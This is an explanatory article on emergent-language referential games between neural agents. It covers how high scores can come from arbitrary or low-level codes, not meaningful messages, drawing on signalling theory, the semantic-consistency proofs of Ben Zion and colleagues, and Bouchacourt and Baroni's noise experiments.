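# Shortcut solutions in emergent-language benchmarks

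## Communication games between neural agents and what a score is taken to show

Emergent language is communication that artificial agents develop among themselves, without being given words or a grammar. Researchers give two neural networks a task that they can solve only by exchanging messages, reward them when they solve it, and then study the code they develop. In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications. Early work mostly tried to explain how human language formed. Interest grew sharply between 2016 and 2018, when researchers turned to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The aim shifted towards building machines that can communicate usefully with one another and, in the long run, with people.

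The most common task in emergent-language research is the discrimination game, which many papers call a referential game. One agent, the sender, sees a target item and writes a message about it. The other agent, the receiver, reads the message and has to pick the target from a set that also contains wrong candidates, called distractors. The score is the share of rounds in which the receiver picks correctly.

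### One round of play

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, designed a very simple version of the game with real photographs. A program draws two pictures at random, say a cat and an apple, and makes the cat the target. The sender gets both pictures, always with the target first, so it can tell which one is the target. It sends exactly one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100 symbols, which have no meaning at the start. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two pictures in random order, and points at one of them. Both agents receive a payoff of 1 if it points at the cat and 0 if it points at the apple.

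Because the order is random, a receiver that ignores the symbol will be right half the time. The two networks share no weights, and their only training signal is the payoff, so they receive no labels for categories such as cats.

The pictures come from 463 everyday concepts in 20 broad categories (animals, vehicles and so on), with 100 photographs for each concept. Each photograph first passes through an image-recognition network that other researchers had trained, and the agents receive its output, a list of 1,000 or 4,096 numbers, instead of raw pixels. Much of the object recognition is therefore done before the game begins. The sender uses these numbers to compute a probability for each symbol and samples one. The receiver computes how well the symbol matches each picture and samples a choice. After every batch of games, a standard learning rule makes the choices that led to a payoff more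 probable.

After training on the version of the game in which both agents see the same two pictures, the agents succeeded in 99 or 100 per cent of new games in every configuration that Lazaridou and her co-authors report. The agents' use of the vocabulary varied much more. A sender whose architecture compared the two pictures number by number used between 38 and 58 of its 100 symbols. A more generic sender used two symbols, whatever the size of the vocabulary, and scored 99 per cent.

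In later designs, the message must convey more information. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018), the sender sees only the target and writes a message of up to 2, 5 or 10 symbols. The receiver chooses among five candidates, which lowers chance accuracy to 20 per cent. *Math Takes Two* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, still uses this format. The sender describes a picture of objects, alone or in rows and columns, and the receiver must find the right picture in a candidate set.

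### From Lewis's lanterns to neural networks

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the game in *Convention* (1969), long before neural networks played it, to answer a puzzle about language. Words seem to be conventional, since nothing in nature makes "cow" the right sound for a cow, but people could hardly have agreed on the first words without already having a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" meeting to agree on words. Lewis wanted an account of convention that needs no agreement, open or tacit.

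His stock example is the lantern code of the American Revolution, which Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) use to lay out the model in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British army is coming but cannot organise the defence. Paul Revere can organise the defence but sees only the church tower. The sexton follows a sender's rule, which maps states of the world to signs: one lantern for an attack by land, two for an attack by sea. Revere follows a receiver's rule, which maps signs to acts. Together, the two rules map states to acts, and both men's payoff depends only on whether the act suits the state. Neither can do better by changing only his own rule, so the pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium. The code is a convention because the opposite code, two lanterns for land and one for sea, would have worked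 just as well.

A code that carries no information can also be stable. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern whatever he sees. Revere's best reply is to ignore the tower and make whatever all-purpose preparations he can, and the sexton then has nothing to gain by changing his signal. This is also a Nash equilibrium. Other codes are partly informative, using the same sign for some states and distinguishing others.

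Lewis assumed rational agents who know a lot about each other. In 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped that assumption and showed that natural selection can produce the same signalling. He later noted that trial-and-error learning has much the same dynamics. Without Lewis's assumption, the theory can also apply to neural networks. In the photograph game, the state is the pair of pictures and which one is the target, the sign is the symbol, the act is pointing, and reinforcement learning replaces rational choice.

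### When the receiver has nothing to choose from

In the reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidate set and must reproduce the sender's input from the message alone. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) describes a simple version in which the input is a list of two to four attributes, such as colour and shape, each with between 4 and 100 possible values. The sender writes a message of fixed length, and the agents win only if the receiver's output matches the input exactly.

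A message has to carry much more information in a reconstruction game than in a discrimination game. Two attributes with a hundred values each give 10,000 possible inputs, so a message that identifies every one of them needs about 13 bits (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3). When both agents see the same two pictures, one bit is enough to say which is the target. The reconstruction experiment used no distractors, partly because earlier work had found that the languages of discrimination games change with the number and distribution of the wrong candidates. A discrimination score is also relative to those candidates, since it is easier to tell a cat from an apple than from another cat.

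### Compositional and holistic codes

Suppose the agents have to communicate about coloured shapes, and that training covers three of the four combinations below.

| Input | Compositional code | Holistic code |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | k p | t m |
| red square | k r | p k |
| blue circle | s p | r r |
| blue square (absent from training) | s r | no message yet |

In the compositional code, each part of the message stands for an attribute of the input: "k" for red, "s" for blue, "p" for circle, "r" for square. In the holistic code, each message is a single label whose parts have no separate meaning, so the "k" in "p k" has nothing to do with the colour or the shape. Agents using either code win every round on the three training inputs. When they meet a blue square for the first time, a sender using the compositional code can write "s r" and the receiver can work out what it means, but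 agents using the holistic code need a new label and more training to learn it.

This is why researchers want compositional codes, and the advantage grows quickly with the number of attributes and values. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 symbols in a compositional code and 100 labels in a holistic one. An eleventh colour adds one symbol to the compositional code and ten labels to the holistic one. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) describes the benefit as letting agents express a new or complex concept with simpler units they already have. In human language, similarly, anyone who knows "red towel" and "green car" can understand "green towel" at first hearing.

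A message can contain several symbols without being compositional. Planer and Godfrey-Smith give the example of binary numbers, where each digit has a fixed value according to its place. Shuffling the assignment of strings to numbers leaves the same strings, but their individual digits no longer stand for anything. Success with new inputs does not by itself show that messages are compositional either. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) discusses experiments in which agents handled unseen data well with messages that scored low on measures of compositionality.

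### Shortcuts, performance and competence

A shortcut is a way of scoring well on a benchmark without the ability that its designers meant it to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea testable by classifying the rules a network could use to turn inputs into outputs. Some rules solve the training data, and some of those also solve new test data from the same distribution, meaning data that the same process generates in the same proportions. Among the rules that solve both, the intended solution also works on test data that differ systematically from the training data (out-of-distribution data), while shortcuts fail.

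Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on images where position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. As long as the test images follow the training layout, a score cannot show whether the network relies on position, pixel count or shape.

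In the photograph game, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni built their 10,000 test games by the same method as the training games, so a perfect score could come from any rule that exploits a regularity common to both sets.

Calling a solution a shortcut presupposes a view of what the task was for. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. Agents that win by comparing the brightness of two pictures have done what the payoff rewarded. The problem arises only when someone takes their score as evidence that they communicate about the objects in the pictures, such as cats.

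Cognitive scientists describe this gap with the terms competence and performance, which go back to Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. Competence is the knowledge inside a system that underlies an ability, and performance is its observable behaviour. For a benchmark, performance is the score and competence is the ability the score stands for. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how the two can differ with one student who cheats and passes, and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. The second case matters as much as the first, because a low score may come from the format of the test or from training that went badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point that neither one success nor one failure settles whether a system has a capacity.

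### From a high score to reusable concepts

The inference at issue is that if the agents score well, their messages carry concepts that they could reuse for new things. If the target is random and only the sender has been told which item it is, a score far above chance does show that the message carries information about the target. But the score alone does not support the claim that this information concerns what is in the picture, such as a cat, rather than some pattern of numbers. It also does not support the claim that the parts of the message, or the symbols, would keep their meaning in new combinations.

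Researchers have rarely relied on the score alone, even in early work. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) warned that agents can learn an efficient code whose meanings do not match those of natural language. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni also examined how the symbols were used. They grouped objects by the symbol the sender most often chose for them and measured how far each group fell into a single category, such as mammals or weapons. In the best case, 46 per cent of the objects belonged to their group's majority category, 27 percentage points more than if symbols had been assigned at random. They wrote that their results "suggest" that the symbols capture general conceptual properties of the objects rather than low-level visual ones.

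They also changed the game to push the agents that way. In the second version, the two agents see different photographs of the same two concepts. The sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, for example, so details peculiar to one photograph don't help them coordinate. Agreement between symbols and categories rose a little, from 41 to 45 per cent in one directly comparable configuration, but the margin over chance fell from 23 points to 21, so the result only weakly supports a claim about concepts.

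*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that a strong benchmark result can indicate broader generalisation only if the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the concepts that the benchmark is about. Either condition can fail in communication games.

Agents fail to learn the concepts when they only match features. For example, a sender might use one symbol for "the brighter picture" and another for "the darker picture". If the receiver follows the same rule, the pair wins every round in which the brightness differs, without any notion of an object. Training does not reward anything richer, since a network that learns to discriminate will pick up whatever feature is sufficient on its data. Agents can get a perfect score even when their messages have no stable meaning, and Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found in *How agents see things* that agents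 could still communicate successfully about pure noise.

Prior knowledge of the test distribution is harder to spot, because the messages may look excellent. Suppose a short program generates all the test pictures by choosing an object and a number. Developers who know this can train the agents beforehand on thousands of similar pictures, or build slots for object and number into the message format by hand. A check for leaked test data would find nothing, because the agents need not have seen any test items. Their messages may even be fully compositional. But if the benchmark was supposed to measure whether agents can develop such messages themselves, the high score reflects the developers' prior knowledge of the test.

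## Why a perfect score does not require meaningful messages

In a discrimination game, the number of candidates determines how much information the message must convey. Picking one of d equally likely candidates takes log₂ d bits, which is 1 bit for two candidates, about 2.3 bits for five and 7 bits for 128. This is true whether the candidates are detailed photographs or short lists of attributes, because the receiver already sees them and only needs to know which one is the target.

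Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, put this in general form. Their inequality uses entropy, the average number of bits it takes to specify an outcome:

entropy of the sender's input ≥ entropy of the messages ≥ entropy of the correct answer, given what the receiver already sees

The first step holds because the sender computes its messages from its input. The second holds for any pair of agents that practically always wins. A perfect score is possible anywhere between the two limits.

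Kharitonov and colleagues then measured how much information trained agents' messages carry. In one game, the sender sees an eight-bit number, and the receiver sees only the last k bits and must output the whole number. The sender could transmit all eight bits every time, but in successful runs the messages carried close to the minimum needed, 8 − k bits. In another game, the agents sorted images of two handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 classes, and the messages again carried little more information than the class. Neither is a discrimination game, but if the same tendency holds there, agents choosing between two photographs have no reason to develop words for 463 kinds of object.

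*A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication* (Zhang, 2024) argues that one or two symbols are usually enough to identify the target among randomly chosen distractors. If ten random pictures show ten different kinds of object, one word for the kind identifies the target. Zhang's main example is a 2017 experiment by Havrylov and Titov, which used 127 photographs as distractors. With a single symbol, their agents succeeded in 60 per cent of games, and allowing more than two symbols brought no significant improvement.

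### An arbitrary code that wins

The few bits that the game requires can encode any property of the pictures. Suppose both agents use the same hash function, a fixed rule that turns any picture into one of K messages. The rule could, for instance, add up all the pixel values and keep the last two digits of the sum, which gives K = 100. Two photographs of the same cat will usually get different messages, and a photograph of a cat may get the same message as a photograph of a teapot. The sender sends the message for the target. The receiver applies the rule to every candidate, discards those with a different message and guesses among the rest.

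To find how often this works, take a set of d candidates and let each of them be the target in turn. If s candidates share a message, the receiver finds each of them with probability 1/s, so on average it gets one of the s right. The expected number of correct picks is therefore the number of different messages that occur in the set. If the rule assigns pictures evenly, a given message is missing from the set with probability (1 − 1/K)^d, so on average K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^d) messages occur. Dividing by d gives

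accuracy = (K/d) × (1 − (1 − 1/K)^d)

For two candidates and 100 messages, the receiver's expected accuracy is 50 × (1 − 0.99²) = 0.995, or 99.5 per cent. Counting the errors directly gives the same result, since the distractor has the same message as the target in one game out of 100, and the receiver guesses wrong in half of those games.

| Candidates (d) | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 10,000 |
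|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 81.9% | 98.0% | over 99.9% |
| 41 | 4.9% | 24.1% | 82.4% | 99.8% |
| 128 | 1.6% | 7.8% | 56.5% | 99.4% |

An alphabet of ten symbols allows ten thousand different four-symbol messages. Adding distractors therefore does little to rule out an arbitrary code if the messages can also be longer.

Testing on new pictures does not reveal the shortcut either, because the rule applies to any picture, including the pure noise on which Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents succeeded. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) gives agents' ability to exploit inscrutable patterns in single inputs as one of two reasons why such games are a poor way to produce systematic language.

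The formula assumes that the program draws the candidates independently, that the receiver breaks ties by guessing, and that both agents see exactly the same image of the target. The last assumption matters most because, if the receiver sees another photograph of the same cat, the pixel sum it computes is unrelated to the sender's, and accuracy falls to chance.

The sender in this code does not use the distractors. If it can see them, as in the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, it needs even fewer messages. With one symbol for the brighter picture and another for the darker, it wins every game except those in which the two are equally bright, compared with 75 per cent of games for a two-message hash.

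### Semantic consistency

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that codes of this arbitrary kind can be optimal. They began with a minimum requirement for meaningful messages that applies to any task. There are usually fewer messages than inputs, so each message stands for a group of inputs. They call a code semantically consistent if the inputs in a group resemble one another more than inputs in general do. Writing X for the input and S(X) for the message that the sender gives it, the condition is

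average over messages m of Var[X | S(X) = m] < Var[X]

Var is the variance, the average squared distance of the inputs from their mean, and each message counts in proportion to how often it occurs. An equivalent test is to pick one input at random and then a second from those with the same message. The code is consistent if the average squared distance between such pairs is smaller than between pairs picked without regard to messages.

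This test is easy to pass, because any reduction in variance is enough, however small. Even a holistic code with a separate label for every input passes, since a group of one has no variance. Consistency is thus a much weaker property than compositionality, but if a code fails the test, hearing the message does not change the receiver's best estimate of the input.

### What the discrimination loss depends on

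Training adjusts the agents to reduce a number called the loss. In the discrimination game that Ben Zion and colleagues analyse, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the receiver gives to the correct candidate. They hold the sender fixed and work out the best possible receiver for it. Like the receiver in the hash code, it keeps the candidates for which the sender would have sent the same message and divides the probability equally among them. If n distractors share the target's message, the loss is log(1 + n).

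How large n tends to be depends on how common the message is. Each of the d − 1 distractors shares the message m with probability P(m), the frequency of m. Averaging over all targets gives their Lemma 5.3, by which a sender is optimal if and only if it minimises

Σ P(m) × E[log(1 + Binomial(d − 1, P(m)))]

where the sum runs over all messages and E is the expected value. With two candidates, this reduces to minimising Σ P(m)², the probability that two randomly drawn inputs get the same message. For two messages in equal use, the sum is 0.5; if one of them accounts for 90 per cent of inputs, it is 0.82.

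These expressions do not depend on what the inputs contain. Shuffling the pictures among the messages, while keeping the number per message the same, would not change the lowest loss a receiver could reach. Each term of the sum is a convex function of P(m), so the sum is smallest when all messages are equally frequent, which gives Corollary 5.4. Any sender that uses all the available messages equally often can therefore reach the best possible loss with a suitable receiver.

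Theorem 5.5 also shows that some optimal codes fail the consistency test, and the paper gives an example that can be checked by hand. The inputs are the twelve numbers from 1 to 6 and from −1 to −6, all equally likely, and there are six messages. The sender uses message 1 for both 1 and −1, message 2 for both 2 and −2, and so on. The single distractor shares the target's message one time in six, and the receiver then has to guess, so the agents win 11 games out of 12. No code with six messages does better if the sender cannot see the distractor. But each group averages zero, as does the whole set, so the code fails the test because the average variance within the groups is 91/6, or about 15.2, the same as the variance of the whole set.

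If the sender instead groups neighbours (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, and the negative numbers in the same way), the agents still win 11 games out of 12, but the variance within groups drops to 0.25. An observer who saw only the scores could not tell the two codes apart.

### Why squared error brings similar inputs together

The two codes get very different results in a reconstruction game whose loss is the squared distance between the receiver's output and the input. The best output for a given message is the mean of the inputs that share it. Under the code that pairs each number with its negative, that mean is always zero, so the receiver outputs zero and the loss is 15.2, the same as if the agents had no channel. Under the code that pairs neighbours, the receiver outputs 1.5, 3.5 and so on, and the loss is 0.25.

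Ben Zion and colleagues show that this holds in general. With the best receiver, the remaining loss is Σ P(m) × Var[X | S(X) = m], which is the left-hand side of the consistency condition. Every optimal code is therefore consistent, provided that the sender can produce at least one consistent code. The proof is short because the definition of consistency and the loss of this game use the same quantity. This makes the positive result nearly true by definition, so the negative result about discrimination is more informative.

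Game theorists had found much the same structure earlier. In *Voronoi Languages*, Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) studied signalling games with a continuous range of inputs, few words and a loss that grows with the distance between the input and the receiver's interpretation. In their simplest example, the sender observes a point between 0 and 1, with every point equally likely, and has two words. The efficient language uses one word for the left half and one for the right, which the receiver interprets as 1/4 and 3/4. In general, each word in an efficient language covers a convex region, which contains every point between any two of its members, so no word can mean "either end but not the middle".

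The benefit comes from measuring distance, so it does not extend to every game called reconstruction. If the receiver gets credit only for an exact match, a near miss scores no better than any other miss. Ben Zion and colleagues treat the version that rewards the probability of the exact input as discrimination over the whole data set. Its optimal codes maximise the mutual information between inputs and messages, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information does not depend on the distance between inputs, so it can be just as high when messages group inputs arbitrarily.

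Semantic consistency also does not depend on how similar messages are to each other. A code could use "k p" for red circles and "k r" for very different inputs and still be semantically consistent. Ben Zion and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which requires inputs with the same or nearly the same messages to be closer together, on average, than random inputs.

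They prove that a reconstruction game leads the sender to such a code if the receiver meets two conditions. Its output must not change too abruptly between similar messages, and its worst error must be at most a quarter of the average error of a receiver that always gives the same answer. In the discrimination game, the same conditions do not guarantee such a code, and the twelve numbers are again the counterexample.

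### What trained agents did

Ben Zion and colleagues also trained agents on two sets of images. Shapes contains computer-generated pictures of a single object, which has one of eight shapes and one of seven colours and appears at a random position, size and angle. MNIST contains handwritten digits. Messages had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. Discrimination agents learned to distinguish the target from 40 distractors, where chance is 2.4 per cent. To test the reconstruction agents on the same task, the researchers chose the candidate closest to the receiver's reconstructed image.

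When a code uses more messages, fewer inputs share each one, which tends to lower the variance among those inputs whatever the messages mean. The experiments therefore compared every code with a shuffled version of itself, which keeps the number of images per message but assigns the images at random. The results below are averaged over five training runs on Shapes and three on MNIST. Topographic similarity is a common measure of compositionality, based on whether similar inputs get similar messages. The last column shows the reduction in variance relative to the shuffled code.

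| Images and training | Accuracy | Messages used | Topographic similarity | Variance within messages | Same, shuffled | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 31.6% | 307 | 0.34 | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes, discrimination | 62.0% | 252 | 0.09 | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| MNIST, reconstruction | 88.0% | 2,524 | 0.37 | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| MNIST, discrimination | 78.8% | 402 | 0.36 | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |

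On Shapes, the discrimination agents were nearly twice as accurate as the reconstruction agents, but their messages had far lower topographic similarity and were much less consistent. Ranking the two codes by score would therefore favor the one that groups images less coherently. The digits show the same difference in consistency. Ben Zion and colleagues also measured how often an image's digit was the most common one for its message. This was true of almost all images under the reconstruction code, though the agents never saw digit labels, and of far fewer under the discrimination code.

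Other measurements fit the theory less well. On MNIST, topographic similarity is nearly the same for reconstruction and discrimination agents. On Shapes, the discrimination agents scored higher on two other compositionality measures, which check whether single symbols or single positions in the message track one attribute (0.32 against 0.11 and 0.19 against 0.04), although their scores varied a lot between runs. The test of spatial meaningfulness, which measures how much less variance there is within clusters of similar messages than with shuffled codes, was inconclusive. The reduction was slightly larger for reconstruction than for discrimination on Shapes (4.4 against 2.9 per cent) and slightly smaller on MNIST (6.8 against 9.2 per cent).

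The distance measure may also favour reconstruction. Ben Zion and colleagues compared images using the internal representation of an encoder that they had trained beforehand to compress and reproduce the same kind of images, because they thought distances between raw pixels might be uninformative. Reproducing images is also the reconstruction agents' task, so the measure might suit their codes for reasons unrelated to meaning. The comparison is therefore not neutral, although the choice of encoder probably does not fully explain the large gaps in consistency.

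### From possible codes to learned codes

The theorem shows that an arbitrary code can be optimal, but it does not show that training leads to one. The experiments suggest that training usually does not produce a completely arbitrary code. Such a code would have about the same variance as its shuffled version. The discrimination codes had 18 and 31 per cent less variance than their shuffled versions, so images with the same message did have something in common.

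These agents had not reached the optimum either. They scored 62.0 per cent on Shapes, whereas a hash code with 10,000 possible messages would score 99.8 per cent against 40 distractors. The hash code would also use about 857 messages for the 896 test images of Shapes, while the trained agents used 252. The theory predicts that discrimination favours an even spread over all the messages, and Ben Zion and colleagues do not explain why the agents fell short of this. Kharitonov and colleagues found that agents tend to send little more information than the task requires, which may partly explain the gap, since identifying one of 41 candidates takes at least 5.4 bits and the channel could carry 13.3.

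Zhang's experiments also suggest that arbitrary codes are hard to learn. The inputs were synthetic objects with 20 attributes of four values each, and the receiver chose among 64 candidates. Zhang selected games in which no single attribute value identified the target. With messages of one symbol from a vocabulary of 80, the agents scored about 35 per cent. By the formula above, an even hash with 80 messages would score 69 per cent, because its score does not depend on which attributes the distractors share with the target.

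Messages can also be somewhat meaningful when the game doesn't require it. In the photograph game, the sender that used only two symbols could have split the objects in any way. Lazaridou and colleagues found by inspection that its symbols roughly separated living from non-living things, and the symbols matched the 20 object categories about 15 percentage points better than chance. The input probably helped, because those agents received the output of an image-recognition network, in which similar objects already have similar numbers.

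The same problem arises in contrastive learning, which trains a single network to represent altered copies of one image more similarly than different images. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that networks with the same contrastive loss can differ greatly in how useful their representations are for later tasks. What a network learns depends on its architecture and training algorithm as well as on the loss. Researchers therefore can't tell from a low loss or a high score whether the code in a communication game is arbitrary, and have to examine the messages.

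The strongest assumption in the proof is that the receiver can compute any function. To use an arbitrary code, the receiver has to reproduce the sender's arbitrary grouping, and a real network can learn some groupings much more easily than others. Ben Zion and colleagues consider a receiver closer to common practice, which turns the message and each candidate into lists of numbers and picks the candidate whose list is most similar to the message's. Arbitrary codes remain optimal if the network that encodes the candidates is unrestricted. With a limited network, the receiver may be unable to use them, and discrimination could then favour consistent codes, though the paper leaves that question open.

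The main results also assume that the program draws the candidates independently, and changing this changes what the game rewards. Ben Zion and colleagues work through two variants that use category labels:

- **Distractors always come from other categories than the target.** The best codes then spread inputs evenly over messages and also keep each message within one category. On MNIST this gave the clearest link between messages and digits. Ten messages, one per digit, would be enough for a perfect score, so nothing rewards describing an image beyond its digit.
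- **The receiver sees another member of the target's category in place of the target.** The best codes maximise the mutual information between messages and categories. A hash of the pixels fails, because the receiver never sees the sender's image.

Drawing every distractor from the target's own category rewards the sender for giving members of that category different messages. The messages then carry little information about the category, even though the test looks harder and therefore better.

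Finally, the proofs treat Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, as a measure of similarity in meaning. This is doubtful for raw pixels. A white triangle on a black background is far from the same triangle moved halfway across the picture, and may be closer to a white square in the original spot. A code that sorted pictures by overall brightness would reduce the pixel variance within each message, so it would count as semantically consistent even if it didn't distinguish any objects.

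## Agents that match low-level image features

In 2018, Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated both versions of the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues. The winning agents treated almost exactly the same pictures as alike, but these similarities matched those in their input only weakly. The agents could also play the game with random numbers in place of pictures. Bouchacourt and Baroni had expected the agents to keep the similarities in their input and attach symbols to them, which might be an easy way to win because similar objects already have similar numbers in the input.

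The replication kept the original design and its 463 concepts, and used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The agents received the 4,096 numbers from the second-to-last layer of VGG, an image-recognition network. The sender had a vocabulary of 100 symbols, and vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols gave the same patterns. Bouchacourt and Baroni call the two versions the same-image game and the different-image game.

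Bouchacourt and Baroni trained each version from 100 sets of random starting weights. They counted a run as successful if the agents won at least 80 per cent of validation games. There were 96 successful runs in the same-image game but only 19 in the different-image game.

### Representational similarity analysis

Each agent converts the numbers for a photograph into a list of its own, called an embedding. Comparing the embeddings of two networks number by number makes no sense, because the lists can differ in length and the same position can stand for different things. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, gets round this by comparing similarities:

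1. Compute how similar the first network's embeddings are for every pair of images in a set. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
2. Do the same for the second network, with the same pairs of images.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists of similarities, which depends only on their rank order.

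With two dogs and a lorry, for example, there are three pairs. The score is 1 if both networks rank the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike, and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. Bouchacourt and Baroni used 4,610 new photographs, which make about 10.6 million pairs. The table gives the scores at the end of training, averaged over runs.

| Game and outcome | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
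|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same images, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different images, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the same-image game, the failed runs stayed closer to the input than the successful ones, and Bouchacourt and Baroni suggested that agents have to drift away from the input to communicate. The different-image game doesn't support this, since its failed runs ended slightly further from the input than its successful ones. Training may cause the drift whether or not the agents learn to win.

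Bouchacourt and Baroni also tested a harmless explanation for drift. The two pictures in a game always show different concepts, so the agents never need to tell one dog from another. If they learned to treat all dogs alike, their scores against the input would fall even though they represented the concepts better. Pictures of the same concept would then be more similar in the sender's embeddings than in the input.

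Photographs of the same concept were less similar in the sender's embeddings than in the input. On average, two such photographs were 1.94 standard deviations more alike than pairs in general in the input, but only 0.57 in the sender's embeddings. For broader classes such as mammals or furniture, the figure fell from 0.61 to 0.30. Among the pairs whose similarity changed most, two photographs of avocados went from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 for the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

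Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents' representations do not capture conceptual properties "at all", which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. The figure of 0.57 is above zero, so photographs of one concept were still more alike than random pairs. In the different-image game, that figure was 1.07, and the figure for broader classes rose from 0.61 to 0.75. Bernard and colleagues found in 2024 that drift can also go towards categories.

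### The noise test

If the agents compare properties that have nothing to do with objects, they should be able to communicate about inputs that contain no objects. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested this with pairs of random vectors. They drew each number from a standard normal distribution, then scaled each vector to length one, as they had done with the vectors of the photographs. The agents received these vectors in place of VGG's output, so the test involved neither photographs nor VGG.

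The table shows the percentage of games that the best agents from each version won. Chance is 50 per cent.

| Training | Test: same images | Test: different images | Test: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different images | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Agents trained on different images did better with noise than with new games of the kind they had trained on. This is probably because both agents had the same two vectors in the noise test, as in the same-image game. A receiver whose two vectors were unrelated to the sender's could only have guessed.

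Random vectors of this length are also easy to tell apart. The cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, so they are almost always nearly at right angles. Each agent first projects its input into its own space, which it can do with any list of 4,096 numbers. Once the two agents' projections agree closely enough, the agents can compare inputs that look nothing like their training data. This fits the theorem that an optimal discrimination code need not group similar inputs together.

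The middle column of the table is evidence for some conceptual content. In a different-image test the agents share no photographs, so they can beat chance only by using something that photographs of the same concept tend to have in common. This could be a colour, such as the green in many photographs of frogs, rather than the concept itself. But agents that relied only on the details of individual photographs would have scored 50 per cent, and even agents trained on identical images scored 72 per cent.

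The agents' success on noise shows that they can win without concepts. They may still use concepts when the input is a photograph, because the same projection can preserve information about objects and also keep random vectors distinct.

### Relative codes

The sender in this game sees both candidates, so its message can describe how they differ, for example with one symbol if the target is the brighter picture and another if it is the darker. Any rule f that turns an input into one number, such as a weighted sum of its 4,096 values, can replace brightness. The sender sends "more" if f is greater for the target than for the distractor, and "less" otherwise. Two random vectors almost never have the same value of f.

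In a relative code, the symbol depends on how the target compares with the other picture, and two symbols, or one bit, are enough. In an absolute code, the symbol depends on the target alone, so agents with two symbols win at most about 75 per cent of games. Lazaridou and colleagues' sender won 99 per cent of its games with two symbols, so it must have compared the two pictures.

A relative code can also look conceptual when researchers group objects by the symbol the sender uses most often for them, as Lazaridou and colleagues did. If f measures how green a picture is, a frog gets "more" next to a taxi but may get "less" next to a lettuce. Over many games, however, objects greener than most will usually get "more". Frogs and lettuces then fall into one group and taxis into the other, although neither symbol means "frog" or even "green".

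Bouchacourt and Baroni looked for a relative code by drawing 1,000 pairs of random vectors and showing each pair to the sender twice, with a different vector as the target each time. The sender's most probable symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of pairs in both versions of the game. They took this as a sign that the agents compare the two inputs.

The result fits an absolute code nearly as well as a relative one. If an absolute code spreads 100 symbols evenly over the inputs, two random vectors will have different symbols 99 per cent of the time. A better test would keep the target and replace the distractor, because this can change the symbol only if the code is relative. The result from the sender with two symbols is stronger evidence for comparison than the result from swapping targets.

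Relative codes can work in the different-image game too, provided that the same concept tends to come out higher for both agents. Each agent computes the difference in f between its own two pictures. If these differences follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the agents agree on which concept has more of the property with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A score of 83 per cent then requires a correlation of about 0.86, and 72 per cent requires about 0.64. If the agents compared a single property, it must have been fairly stable across photographs of the same concept, as colour often is.

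Bouchacourt and Baroni call the properties low-level, but their experiments do not show what the properties are. The 4,096 numbers come from a network that had learned to recognise objects, so even a single number could indicate fur or wheels. Researchers have to change such a network to find out how much of the meaning in a code comes from it.

### Untrained visual networks

Verma (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Visual Learning in Referential Games*, gave agents visual features from a network with random weights, and they still learned to communicate. Verma also used Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions of a picture that most influence a network's output, and found that agents often relied on regions unrelated to the objects. Such a region can still be a clue to the object, as water is for a fish, so the Grad-CAM results alone don't establish what the messages were about. Agents made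 better use of high-level features when they had to communicate within a population.

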